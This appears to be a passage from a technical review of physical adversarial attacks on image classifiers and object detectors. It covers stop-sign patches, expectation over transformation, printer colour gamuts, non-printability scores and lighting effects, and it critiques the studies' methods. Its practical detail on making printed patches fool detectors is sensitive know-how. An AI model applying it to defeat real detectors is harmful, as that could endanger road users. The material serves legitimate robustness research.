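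Kurakin and colleagues also applied individual changes in software. Altering brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. The small effect of brightness fits the argument about cancelling, since the perturbations were fine-grained and a brightness change shifts all the pixel values together. They did not test changes in hue, and the result may not apply to patches with large areas of one colour.

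### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed the page almost straight on, but a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation removes most of the threat. When they photographed perturbed stop signs printed on A4 paper, the destruction rate for the iterative method rose from 32% at half a metre to 86% at a metre and a half. They then drove towards larger prints with a detector running in the car, and the detector mistook a perturbed sign for something else in only two frames. They reasoned that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise the sign.

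The experiment had a weak baseline, because the detector found only 11% of the unaltered, closely cropped signs before printing. The attack was also crude. Lu and colleagues tried to lower every number in the detector's output, including the box coordinates, and they accept that this may have weakened the attack. They left open whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions.

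Anish Athalye of OpenAI replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 was enough for the classifier to recognise a cat again. But by including random changes of scale, rotation and position in the optimisation, he made an image that still fooled the classifier under those changes. He told Quartz that his team had reproduced the Illinois group's result "in a sense" before looking for a way around it (*Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*).

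*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises for the average effect over many simulated conditions. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier answer "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier answered "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong answer 16 times and correctly identified a turtle twice. For a baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso, it answered "espresso" in 59 photographs. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

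Athalye and colleagues found that the printed colours on their turtle were clearly wrong and varied from one print to the next. They therefore varied each colour channel in the simulation, multiplying it by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. They did not need to know the actual error in advance, as long as the pattern worked across a range that included something close to it. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the pattern more visible. They expected that more accurate printing, or a finer model of the printer's colours, would have allowed a smaller change.

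This settled the matter for classifiers, at least with the camera at a roughly constant distance, but not for detectors, which have to find the object as well as name it. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported on stop signs that another group had used to fool a classifier. That classifier had received close crops of the sign, at 32 by 32 pixels. Two standard detectors, given the original pictures and videos, found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune.

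Two months later, three of the four researchers did so themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed three stop-sign patterns, all of which reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into video. They had stopped optimising the first two once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation images. The third ran for a large fixed number of steps and came out much more extreme. They printed all three and filmed them from a passing car, with an ordinary stop sign nearby:

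| Pattern | Detected as a file | Detected as a print | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 frames | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 10 of 110 frames | 43% | 48% |
| Third | 1 of 40 frames | 37% | 74% |

Only the third print did clearly worse than the ordinary sign. We would expect this from the margin argument, because an optimiser that stops as soon as it succeeds leaves little room for error. The ordinary signs were smaller, 20 inches across rather than 30, so the comparison probably understates the effect of all three patterns. However, some of the third pattern's success may be due to its poor contrast with the trees behind it. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) object in *ShapeShifter* that even a person would have had trouble seeing it.

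Chen and colleagues produced stronger evidence. They changed only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering, and optimised the change over random positions, rotations and sizes. Indoors, from 5 to 40 feet and at several angles, their more conspicuous sign made Faster R-CNN report a person in 87% of cases. Their signs also worked from a moving car. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) made YOLOv2 miss a stop sign in about 85% of indoor video frames. Outdoors, a full poster succeeded in 72.5% of frames and a set of stickers in 63.5%. They had not optimised the poster for Faster R-CNN, but it also succeeded against that detector in 85.9% of frames indoors and only 40.2% outdoors.

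Adversarial examples can therefore work against a moving camera, provided the attacker plans for the variation and accepts a visible pattern. In July 2017, Lu and his co-authors were right about the examples they had tested, which nobody had optimised for a moving camera, but they greatly overstated that result in their title.

### Some colours tolerate more error than others

The 2017 experiments varied colour along with everything else, whereas Bayer and colleagues (2026) changed one colour at a time in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*. Their camouflage consists of irregular cells in a few colours, and the optimiser can move the cells but not change the colours. They applied it digitally to the clothes of computer-generated people. With one green palette, the detector's average precision was 0.60 when the cells were arranged randomly and 0.29 when the arrangement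 was optimised.

With the whole palette replaced by another, the patterns did no better than random ones. Changes to a single colour had smaller effects, which varied in size. Making the darkest green more saturated had almost no effect, but making it brighter raised average precision by up to about 0.17, more than half of what the optimisation had gained.

However, these two changes differ greatly in size. The dark green is (12, 20, 8) on a 0 to 255 scale. Full saturation would turn it into about (7, 20, 0), a shift of at most 8 in any channel. Full brightness would turn it into (153, 255, 102), a light lime green, which is a larger shift than any ordinary printing error. The test therefore shows that a designer can ignore the saturation of a nearly black colour, but it gives little evidence of how much a realistic error in brightness would matter. Bayer and colleagues ran the test on one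 pattern and left physical trials and colour calibration to future work.

Shifting a different green in the same palette towards cyan made the pattern stronger, but shifting it further, towards purple, made the pattern weaker. The optimiser could not change the colours, so they were not necessarily the best ones for the final arrangement. If it had found the best possible colours, every small error would have made the pattern worse. An orange square that somebody picked from a drawer is not optimised for colour either, and a pattern may also fall short of the best colours if its optimiser stopped early or had to keep to printable ones. The gradient with respect to colour is then usually not zero, so a small error can raise or lower the score.

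Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed each of their stop sign patterns in a darker and a brighter version, but their results are weak physical evidence of this sensitivity. Faster R-CNN found the dark print of the third pattern in 50% of frames and the bright print in 23%. Harder filming conditions explain most of that difference, because the detector also found the ordinary sign nearby in 94% of frames in the dark print's test and 51% in the bright print's.

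*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which repeated the 2016 printing test, gives better evidence that the physical process can help. Perturbations computed only from the files lost their effect in print. Others, computed from the model's outputs on photographed prints, reduced its accuracy to zero in many cases but did poorly when tested digitally.

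## Colours that printers and materials can reproduce

A screen shows the orange square by emitting red light, some green and a little blue. A printed square reflects part of the light that falls on it, and its inks absorb the rest. Yellow ink absorbs mostly blue light, magenta ink mostly green, and cyan ink mostly red.

Most printers can't vary the strength of an ink from point to point, so they print tiny dots and vary the area that these cover. At a normal distance, the eye or the camera averages them. Inks combine where their dots overlap, which gives three inks up to eight surface colours: bare paper, each ink alone, each pair, and all three. Black as a fourth ink doubles the number to 16. *Digital Color Imaging*, a survey of how devices record and reproduce colour, describes Neugebauer's model of the mixture. In this model, the reflectance R of a printed area (the fraction of light it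 returns at each wavelength) is an average weighted by area:

R = a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + … + aₙRₙ, with a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Each Rᵢ is the reflectance of one surface colour, and aᵢ is the share of the area it covers. Suppose solid yellow reflects (0.80, 0.65, 0.06) of the red, green and blue light, magenta over yellow reflects (0.70, 0.06, 0.04), and black reflects 0.02 of each. If yellow alone covers 13% of the square, magenta over yellow 73% and black 14%, the average reflectance is (0.62, 0.13, 0.04) in linear values. An image file would store this as (0.81, 0.40, 0.22), almost exactly the orange we wanted.

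The file value (1, 0, 0), a fully saturated red, calls for a surface that returns all of the red light and none of the green or blue. The average colour of printed dots can't be redder than the reddest surface among them, which here returns only 70% of the red light and a little of the green and blue. No arrangement of dots can therefore match the file's red, though a screen can show it by leaving its green and blue elements dark. The range of colours that a given combination of printer, ink and material can reproduce is called its gamut.

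Light can enter the paper between two dots of ink, scatter, and come out through an inked spot. According to *Digital Color Imaging*, this scattering makes Neugebauer's simple formula predict the gamut poorly in practice, so printing firms that care about quality often rely on large numbers of measurements. Printers with more than four inks have a larger gamut.

A printer's gamut is usually smaller than a screen's, but it includes some colours that the screen cannot display. According to CreativePro's *Out of Gamut*, print cannot readily match a monitor's pure blue, and most monitors cannot display solid cyan ink. An optimiser that works in ordinary file values can therefore select a blue that the printer will not match, but it cannot specify the cyan that the printer could reproduce.

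### Moving a colour into the gamut

An image's colours have to be converted for the printer that will print it. Most operating systems and image editors do this with ICC profiles, files that relate a device's own numbers to colours in a shared, device-independent space. *Image-Processing Techniques for the Creation of Presentation-Quality Astronomical Images* describes how the software uses the file's profile to convert each colour into the shared space, and then converts it into the printer's own numbers.

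The user can choose between four rules, called rendering intents, for handling colours outside the gamut. IBM's *Rendering intents* explains that with the perceptual intent, the printer shifts all the colours, even those it could have matched, so that they fit and keep their relations to one another. The relative colorimetric intent changes only the colours outside the gamut. According to *rendering intent*, a page in the manual for the photo software darktable, these colours keep their lightness but change in saturation. The saturation intent roughly keeps their saturation and changes their lightness. The absolute colorimetric intent also preserves the original white, so a creamy white stays creamy on bright paper.

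The choice of rendering intent can alter an adversarial pattern considerably. Suppose the pattern relies on the contrast between two vivid blues of the same hue and lightness, both outside the printer's gamut. The relative colorimetric intent may map them to the same printed blue, removing the contrast. The perceptual intent would keep some of the contrast but might also shift a neighbouring orange that the printer could have reproduced exactly. Two testers using the same file and printer can therefore get different printed colours if one changes the rendering intent and the other leaves it on the default.

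### Measuring the difference between two colours

Colour scientists describe a surface colour by three CIELAB coordinates: L* for lightness from 0 to 100, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The distance from grey, √(a*² + b*²), is the chroma C*, and the direction is the hue angle. The orange in the file has L* = 55, C* = 59 and a hue angle of 51°.

CIELAB distances match visible differences only approximately, and the CIEDE2000 formula corrects them:

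ΔE00 = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T·(ΔC′/S_C)·(ΔH′/S_H)]

ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, after a small adjustment to a*. The divisors S_L, S_C and S_H are larger where people are less sensitive to these differences, and R_T corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue in blues. The duller orange from the earlier example, (0.74, 0.43, 0.23), is 11 units from the original in plain CIELAB, but ΔE00 is only 4.4, mainly because a loss of chroma is less noticeable in a high-chroma colour. Most people would see the difference without searching for it if the two colours were side by side.

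The formula is most reliable for differences of about this size. ISO/CIE (2022) sets reference conditions of two samples touching each other on a grey background in simulated daylight, with typical differences of 0 to 5 CIELAB units. Two colours with a ΔE00 of 14 are plainly different, but not necessarily exactly twice as different as two colours with a ΔE00 of 7. The standard also excludes areas that appear to reflect light specularly, such as the highlight on a glossy sticker (BSI, *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 Colour-Difference Formula*).

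A more basic limitation here is that ΔE00 measures colour differences as people see them. A detector receives pixel values, and it may respond strongly to a change that people hardly see or not respond to one that they find obvious.

### Paper, vinyl, fabric and coloured objects

The material under the ink affects the printed colour as much as the ink does. Ordinary inks cannot produce a colour lighter than the bare sheet, so greyish paper darkens the lightest colours a printer can reproduce. Uncoated paper absorbs ink and tends to give dull colours, while coated paper and vinyl hold more of the ink near the surface. This is one reason for sticker makers to prefer them, although their smoother surfaces are often glossy.

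Fabric has its own colour too. Ink acts roughly as a filter over the fabric, so the linear values of the two colours multiply. Printing the orange in transparent ink on a blue T-shirt that reflects (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) of the light gives about (0.12, 0.04, 0.02), which a file would store as (0.38, 0.22, 0.15), a dark brown. Textile printers avoid this by putting a layer of white ink underneath or by using white cloth.

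The surface colour of a solid object can also depend on the material underneath. *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing* (2015) concerns printers that build objects from translucent coloured materials, where light passes through several layers before it reflects back out. The gamut grew as the number of coloured layers rose from 3 to 18. Two objects printed from the same file and materials may therefore differ in colour if the printing software applied a different number of coloured layers to each.

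Ready-made objects are not limited to the colours a printer can produce. Coloured plastic or paint can be more vivid than any print, and fluorescent orange tape converts some of the shorter-wavelength light that hits it into extra orange light. The tester then has to choose from a short list of available items, and the digital test should use each item's measured colour, not the colour in a shop's product picture.

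An attack can work with only a few colours. The digital camouflage in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* worked with all five palettes tested. Arranging the cells well lowered the detector's average precision from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29. These patterns lost their effect when repainted, so it is better to choose the palette before arranging the cells.

### The non-printability score

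Pixel-by-pixel optimisers don't start from a list of colours, and most researchers steer them towards printable ones with a penalty. Sharif and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2016, for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. If P is a set of printable colours, the non-printability score of a pixel p̂ is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, multiplied over all p in P

A pixel's score is zero if it matches a printable colour exactly, since one of the factors is then zero. The score of a pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. In the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues sum over the distinct colours instead, so each colour counts once, however many pixels it fills. Either way, the attacker multiplies the pattern's score by a weight and adds it to the quantity that the optimiser minimises, so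 an unprintable colour can remain in the pattern if it helps the attack enough.

Unless a pixel is extremely close to a printable colour, the product mostly measures its distance from the palette as a whole. Suppose P holds 30 colours and file values run from 0 to 1. One pixel is 0.05 away from a printable colour and 0.9 away from the other 29, so its score is 0.05 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.002. A second pixel is 0.3 away from its nearest printable colour and 0.6 away from the others, so its score is 0.3 × 0.6²⁹, or about 0.0000001. The second pixel would print much less accurately, yet its score is about 20,000 times lower because it is closer to the other 29 colours.

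Later work often uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, defines the score as the sum of the squares of these distances and attributes that formula to Sharif and colleagues. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the distance without squaring it. Both formulas measure printability better than the product does, but at least three formulas now share one name, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

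All three also measure distance in red, green and blue file values, where equal steps can look very unequal. Adding 0.1 to the green channel of our orange changes it by a ΔE00 of about 11, while adding 0.1 to the red channel of the brightest file green, (0, 1, 0), changes it by less than 0.3, which nobody would notice. The score treats the two errors as equal. A perceptual distance would fix this for human viewers, but it's less clear that it would help predict a detector's output.

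The score's most practical weakness is the set P. Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers typically compute the score against a generic list of colours, which may not match the printer in use. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but they also apply it to the original score, where it seems mistaken. Tan and colleagues describe the procedure they took from Sharif's work, which is to print a palette that samples a fifth of the RGB values, photograph it, and reduce the result to 30 representative colours. These steps measure the user's own printer, together with the camera and light used for the photograph. The mismatch arises when someone copies the 30 colours without repeating the measurement.

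Tan and colleagues then tested how well printing preserved the colours of their patches. They printed three patches on white cotton T-shirts and compared the distribution of hues before and after printing. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, the similarities were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.82. They credit the non-printability score with greatly reducing the loss of colour, but they didn't print a patch optimised without it, so the test doesn't establish this. Hue is also the part of a colour least likely to change with fading. For example, the orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and the much paler (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) have the same hue in the colour system they used. A distribution also ignores position, so swapping the positions of two equally common colours would leave it unchanged.

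*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that printed patches meant to make a detector see a stop sign never raised its confidence to 0.5, and attributes this to the narrower range of colours that the score allows. This explanation is plausible and widely shared, since limiting the colours should weaken an attack, but glare or the camera could equally be the cause. Testing it requires changing the available colours and nothing else.

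### A chart of 216 colours

For their vehicle decals, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours (six levels in each of three channels would give this number), scanned it, and used markers in the corners to straighten the scan. They then compared each requested colour with the printed one.

The median ΔE00 was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of 46%. If our orange lost 46% of its chroma but kept its lightness and hue, it would become a terracotta of about (0.69, 0.46, 0.35), with a ΔE00 of about 9 from the original. The higher median suggests that many colours also changed in lightness or hue.

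Some of the measured change may come from the scanner. *Digital Color Imaging* notes that most desktop scanners need a separate calibration for each set of inks or dyes and make large colour errors without it. Scanner lamps also tend to differ from daylight. Shrestha and colleagues describe no calibration, so the 14.4 is best treated as the combined error of one printer, one material and one scanner. It would be a poor estimate of the error for a different printer, or the same printer with different paper.

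When a pattern uses measured colours, the tester also has to convert each one back to the file colour that produced it before printing. If orange in the file prints as terracotta and the optimiser uses terracotta in its pattern, the tester has to send the printer orange. Sending terracotta would probably produce an even duller colour. The description of the physical trial doesn't mention this reverse lookup. If the researchers skipped it, the decals on their model vehicles had the wrong colours despite the measurement.

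### Two patches that differ only in their inks

For their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues optimised one patch with colours from an evenly spaced RGB cube, which they treat as the usual default, and another with colours from the measured chart. Apart from the colours, all 17 recorded settings were the same for both patches, including patch size, number of steps and the two models attacked, SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet.

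Their method penalises colours using ΔE00, but it is stricter than a non-printability score because a separate step replaces each colour with the nearest one in the ink set. The optimiser therefore cannot gain attack strength by using unprintable colours. The median ΔE00 between the patch's colours and the nearest reproducible colour was 8.0 for the cube patch and 0.0 for the measured one. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the printer can reproduce every colour in the measured patch, but a median of zero only guarantees this for half of them, and the ink set also included colours added from the original cargo marking.

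From a single run of each, the measured patch looked better on all six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. They then repeated both optimisations with two more random seeds, which change the random choices made along the way. These are the mean success rates over three runs:

| Model | Cube colours | Measured colours | Difference in points | Do the ranges of the runs overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
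| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | No |
| FCN-R50 | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | No |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | No |
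| FCOS | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely separate |
| RetinaNet | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | Yes |

The measured colours raised the success rate on three of the six fixed-class segmentation models. They lowered it on CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that segments whatever a text prompt describes, and on two of the four detectors. Shrestha and colleagues treat the result for Faster R-CNN as unresolved because its ranges are only 0.04 points apart.

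Each patch had only three runs, which is a small sample. If the ink sets made no difference, all three runs of one patch would still do better than all three runs of the other in one comparison out of ten. We would expect about one such result among twelve comparisons, and there were seven even with Faster R-CNN excluded. The twelve comparisons are not independent, because every model was tested on the same six patches, but the larger differences are also many times the variation between runs.

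Their practical importance varies a lot. The half-point gain on SegFormer-B2 hardly matters, and the biggest gain is on DeepLabv3-R101, which found only about a quarter of the bare vehicles. The loss on CLIPSeg is more serious than it looks because the plain cargo marking already succeeded in 32.6% of cases with the prompt "a car". Net of that baseline, success fell from 22.7 points to 10.8.

These results come from simulation, where the cube patch kept colours that the printer cannot reproduce. They show what an attacker loses or gains in simulation by accepting the printer's colours in advance, but not which patch would work better in print. The cube patch would lose some of its colours when printed and the measured patch should lose fewer, so the measured patch might do better in print even against models where it was weaker on the screen. Shrestha and colleagues used only the measured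 patch in their physical trial, so they didn't compare the two in print.

### Why the printer's colours sometimes helped

One explanation for the gains is that duller or fewer colours push the optimiser towards a simpler pattern, which survives better when the camera is high above the vehicle. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues optimised eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0. They changed the chroma of the eight measured inks, the number of inks taken from the chart, or the hues, giving each ink a random new hue but keeping its lightness and chroma.

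| Ink set | Number of inks | Mean chroma | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured colours | 8 | 32.8 | 15.1% |
| Half the chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 10.3% |
| 1.5 times the chroma | 8 | 47.7 | 14.6% |
| Twice the chroma | 8 | 58.6 | 14.2% |
| Fewer inks | 3 | 31.9 | 11.0% |
| Fewer inks | 5 | 31.7 | 11.9% |
| More inks | 16 | 34.0 | 10.7% |
| More inks | 32 | 33.7 | 12.6% |
| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 3.5% |
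| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 11.3% |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 13.6% |

Low saturation cannot explain the advantage. The cube colours have a mean chroma of 54.6, and the two palettes on either side of that value did about as well as the measured one. Only the palette with half the chroma did clearly worse, though it should have done better if low saturation helped. The number of inks had no consistent effect.

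Changing only the hues gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The three results have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, about three times the 1.8-point variation between repeated runs with the same colours. Converting the new colours to file values clipped some of them, so the three palettes don't exactly match the original in chroma. But palette C lost the most chroma and had the highest success rate of the three, so clipping probably doesn't explain the spread. Most of the spread comes from palette A. The other two are only 2.3 points apart, which could easily be chance.

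In the table, only the set of eight inks did clearly better than the cube colours, which averaged 10.6% on this model. The sets of 3, 5, 16 and 32 inks, which come from the same chart, did little better, at 10.7% to 12.6%. The two more vivid versions of the set of eight shared its hues and kept nearly all of its advantage, so the cause may be a lucky combination of eight hues rather than anything about the printer. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Shrestha and colleagues, who conclude that the particular colours a printer can reproduce matter more than their number or vividness.

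The evidence for either reading is thin. Each palette had a single optimisation run, and Shrestha and colleagues estimate that differences below about four points could be noise. Most differences in the table are that small, including those between the set of eight and some of the other sets from the chart. The team also tested only SegFormer-B0, although their main comparison had shown that the same ink set can help against one model and hurt against another. They leave the mechanism open and propose testing many more random palettes, with several runs of each, to find out whether the measured colours are unusual.

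## How light and surface reflection change the colour

The printer, or the maker of a coloured material, fixes how much of each wavelength the orange square reflects. What leaves the square also depends on the wavelengths in the light, and what the camera records depends on how sensitive it is to each of them. For a colour channel k (red, green or blue), the sensor's reading is

C_k = ∫ E(λ) · R(λ) · S_k(λ) dλ

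Here λ is the wavelength, E(λ) the strength of the light on the surface, R(λ) the reflectance and S_k(λ) the sensitivity of the channel, including its colour filter. The integral multiplies E, R and S_k at each wavelength and adds up the products. In an ordinary camera the wavelengths run from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres.

Software usually simplifies this to one number per channel, C_k ≈ E_k · R_k. The orange square reflects 0.604 of the red light, 0.133 of the green and 0.033 of the blue. Under a warm lamp whose red, green and blue strengths are (1, 0.6, 0.3), the reading is (0.604, 0.080, 0.010). A camera that didn't correct for the lamp's colour would store this as (0.80, 0.31, 0.10), a redder and more saturated orange than the (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) in the file.

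The shortcut is exact if either the light or the reflectance is constant across all the wavelengths a channel responds to. But a channel often covers a hundred nanometres or more, and the spectra of lamps and pigments can vary a lot within that range.

### Materials that match under one lamp only

Suppose a tester wants to replace a printed orange with orange tape. The print reflects 0.7 of the orange light and 0.5 of the deep red, the tape reflects 0.5 of the orange and 0.7 of the deep red, and at all other wavelengths they are the same. The eye's long-wavelength receptors and the camera's red channel each respond to both bands. For simplicity, let the eye give the two bands equal weight, and let the camera give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In even light both bands have strength 1. A certain LED lamp emits 1.5 in the orange and only 0.5 in the deep red. Multiplying light, reflectance and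 weight in each band and adding the two products gives these readings:

| Observer and light | Print | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, even light | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eye, LED lamp | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Camera, even light | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The two look the same to a person in even light but different under the LED lamp. Colour scientists call such a pair metamers. The third row shows that a camera may separate two colours that look the same to a person, because its filters weight the spectrum differently from the eye. Every pair that matches to the eye would also match in the camera only if the camera's sensitivity curves were weighted sums of the eye's, and those of ordinary cameras only come close.

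This is mainly a problem when the two materials contain different pigments. Two sheets from the same printer and inks have similar reflectance curves, so they usually still match when the lamp changes. Tape, paint or dyed cloth chosen to match a print may stop matching it under a different lamp. A colour difference (ΔE00) of zero between them applies only to one light and a standard human observer.

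The integral doesn't apply to fluorescent tape, because the tape absorbs light at one wavelength and emits it at another. The tape can glow in daylight, which contains ultraviolet, and look fairly ordinary under a lamp that emits little light at the wavelengths that excite it.

### Gloss adds the colour of the light

Light leaves most surfaces by two routes. Some of it enters the material, scatters among the pigment particles and comes out again in all directions, without the wavelengths that the pigment has absorbed. This is diffuse reflection, and it carries the colour that we attribute to the object. The rest bounces off the outer surface before it reaches any pigment. This specular reflection keeps the colour of the light (coloured metals such as gold are an exception). With one number per channel, the reading becomes

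C_k = E_k · (d · R_k + g)

The factor d is 1 where the light hits the surface head-on and falls to 0 where the light runs parallel to the surface. The gloss g is the amount of specular reflection towards the camera, and it is the same in every channel.

Gloss from a white lamp lowers a colour's saturation because it adds the same amount of light to every channel. For example, if a red surface has linear values of (0.60, 0.10, 0.10) under white light and gloss adds 0.20 to each channel, the camera receives (0.80, 0.30, 0.30). The difference between the largest and smallest channels stays at 0.50, but saturation, defined here as that difference divided by the largest channel, falls from 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 to 0.50/0.80 = 0.63.

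The loss of saturation looks larger in the finished file. Gloss changes the encoded values from (0.80, 0.35, 0.35), a strong red, to (0.91, 0.58, 0.58), a salmon pink, and by the same formula saturation falls from 0.56 to 0.36. A tester who reports a loss of saturation should therefore say which values were used to calculate it.

The amount of glare that reaches the camera depends on the surface's finish and the angle. Clear plastic or varnish with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))² = 4% of the light that strikes it head-on, and more at a slant. A smooth surface reflects all of this light in one direction, so the reflection of a bare bulb can be much brighter than white paper even at 4%, and it turns part of the pattern into a white spot.

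A matte surface spreads the same reflection over many directions, so the camera gets a little of it from almost everywhere. This haze affects dark colours most. Suppose it adds 0.04 to a black ink that reflects 0.02 and to paper that reflects 0.80. In encoded values, the black rises from 0.15 to 0.27 and the paper only from 0.91 to 0.93, so the contrast between them drops from 0.75 to 0.65. Matte film removes the white spot but slightly fades the whole pattern. This is usually better for the attacker, because a spot can erase the part of the pattern it covers.

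A tester can quickly check for gloss by turning a polarising filter in front of the lens. Light that reflects off plastic or varnish at a slant is partly polarised, while diffuse light mostly isn't. If the colours deepen as the filter turns, gloss was diluting them.

### Tilt, curves, shade and bounced light

A seven-centimetre square on a cup eight centimetres across covers about 100° of the cup's circumference, 50° to each side of the middle. With the lamp right behind the camera, the edges of the square get cos 50° = 0.64 of the light that the middle gets. If the lamp stands 60° to one side instead, the near edge gets almost full light, and the farthest fifth of the square gets no direct light. A glossy square will also show a bright vertical strip where the cup's surface faces halfway between lamp and camera, 30° from the middle. A tester can turn a flat sign until the camera no longer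 sees the reflection, but a curved surface nearly always has some part that reflects the lamp into the camera.

Schack and colleagues may have measured this effect when they turned a patch on the cup by 60° about one axis. The detector's confidence in the cup was 0.14 with the patch turned one way and 0.66 with it turned the other. The patch looks equally narrow to the camera both ways, but it faces different parts of the room. Other causes are possible, because the pattern isn't symmetrical and the confidences varied widely between pictures.

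A shadow that halves the light lowers an encoded value of 0.50 to about 0.36, because the linear value falls from 0.214 to 0.107. Halving the encoded value directly would wrongly give 0.25. The shadow also reduces contrast within a pattern. Neighbouring values of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.44 and 0.29, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. This weakens an optimised pattern in the same way as fading does.

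Outdoors, shade also has a different colour from sunlight. Suppose sun and sky together give white light of (1, 1, 1) in red, green and blue, and the sky contributes (0.15, 0.20, 0.30) of it. Only the sky's light reaches the shade, so white paper there reflects twice as much blue as red. If the shadow's edge runs across the pattern, the shaded part is darker and bluer than the rest, and no single adjustment of the whole pattern can reproduce that difference.

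Nearby surfaces act as further light sources, and the light they reflect matters most where direct light is weakest. A lit green tablecloth might add (0.015, 0.060, 0.015) to the light on the cup. In full lamplight of (1, 1, 1), this raises the green channel by 6%, which hardly matters. In a shaded spot where only (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) arrives from elsewhere, the total becomes (0.115, 0.160, 0.115), which is nearly 40% stronger in green than in red.

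Reflection can make colours more vivid as well as duller. In the fold of an orange shirt, some light strikes the cloth twice before it reaches the camera, and the dye filters it both times. Two reflections square the cloth's reflectance in red, green and blue, from (0.604, 0.133, 0.033) to (0.365, 0.018, 0.001), which is a dark and very saturated red. Gloss would have moved the colour of the same cloth towards white. An attacker therefore can't prepare for real light just by assuming that all colours will fade.

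Including the bounced light B, the three-number model is

C_k = E_k · (d · R_k + g) + B_k · R_k

and d, g, E and B can all change from one point of the placement to the next. The usual pasting formula sets d to 1, g and B to 0 and E to white everywhere. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, a benchmark for patches on road signs, criticise earlier digital tests for ignoring many such real-world factors, and they adjust their own digital patches for pose, location and lighting.

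### One indoor scene under a controllable lamp

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh measured the effect of light more directly than the other physical tests so far. They set up a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room, and lit the scene with an IKEA lamp with adjustable colour and brightness. They photographed the scene with a webcam, and repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second webcam.

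Schack and colleagues printed two patches on ordinary paper. The global patch can go anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress all of YOLOv3's correct detections. The local patch has to overlap the one object it hides from another detector, YOLOv5. They scored the global patch by mean average precision (mAP) and the local patch by YOLOv5's confidence in the object.

The brightness test varied the light from 4 to 61 lux with the camera's exposure time fixed. The printed global patch worked in dim light but lost its effect once the picture became so bright that pixel values clipped at their maximum. The detector then did as well as on the scene without a patch. The digital patch worked about equally well over the whole range.

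Even 61 lux is dim, since offices commonly have several hundred. The picture clipped because Schack and colleagues deliberately set a fixed exposure that would overexpose it, a problem they regard as common in uses such as driving. Ordinary automatic exposure would have darkened the picture. The result therefore applies to overexposed photographs, and a patch may still work in a bright room.

They also noticed that a range of 4 to 61 lux in the room corresponded to a range of only about 68 to 243 in the brightness they calculated from the images. They attributed this to the exposure settings, the distribution of light in the room and the position of the light sensor. The encoding of image files may be a simpler explanation. If a surface has an encoded value of 243 out of 255 and the light reaching it falls by a factor of 61/4, the sRGB curve takes that value to 69, almost exactly the 68 they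 found. The match could be partly luck, because their number describes a whole scene with some clipped areas, but a tester who reads brightness from encoded pixels should expect this kind of compression.

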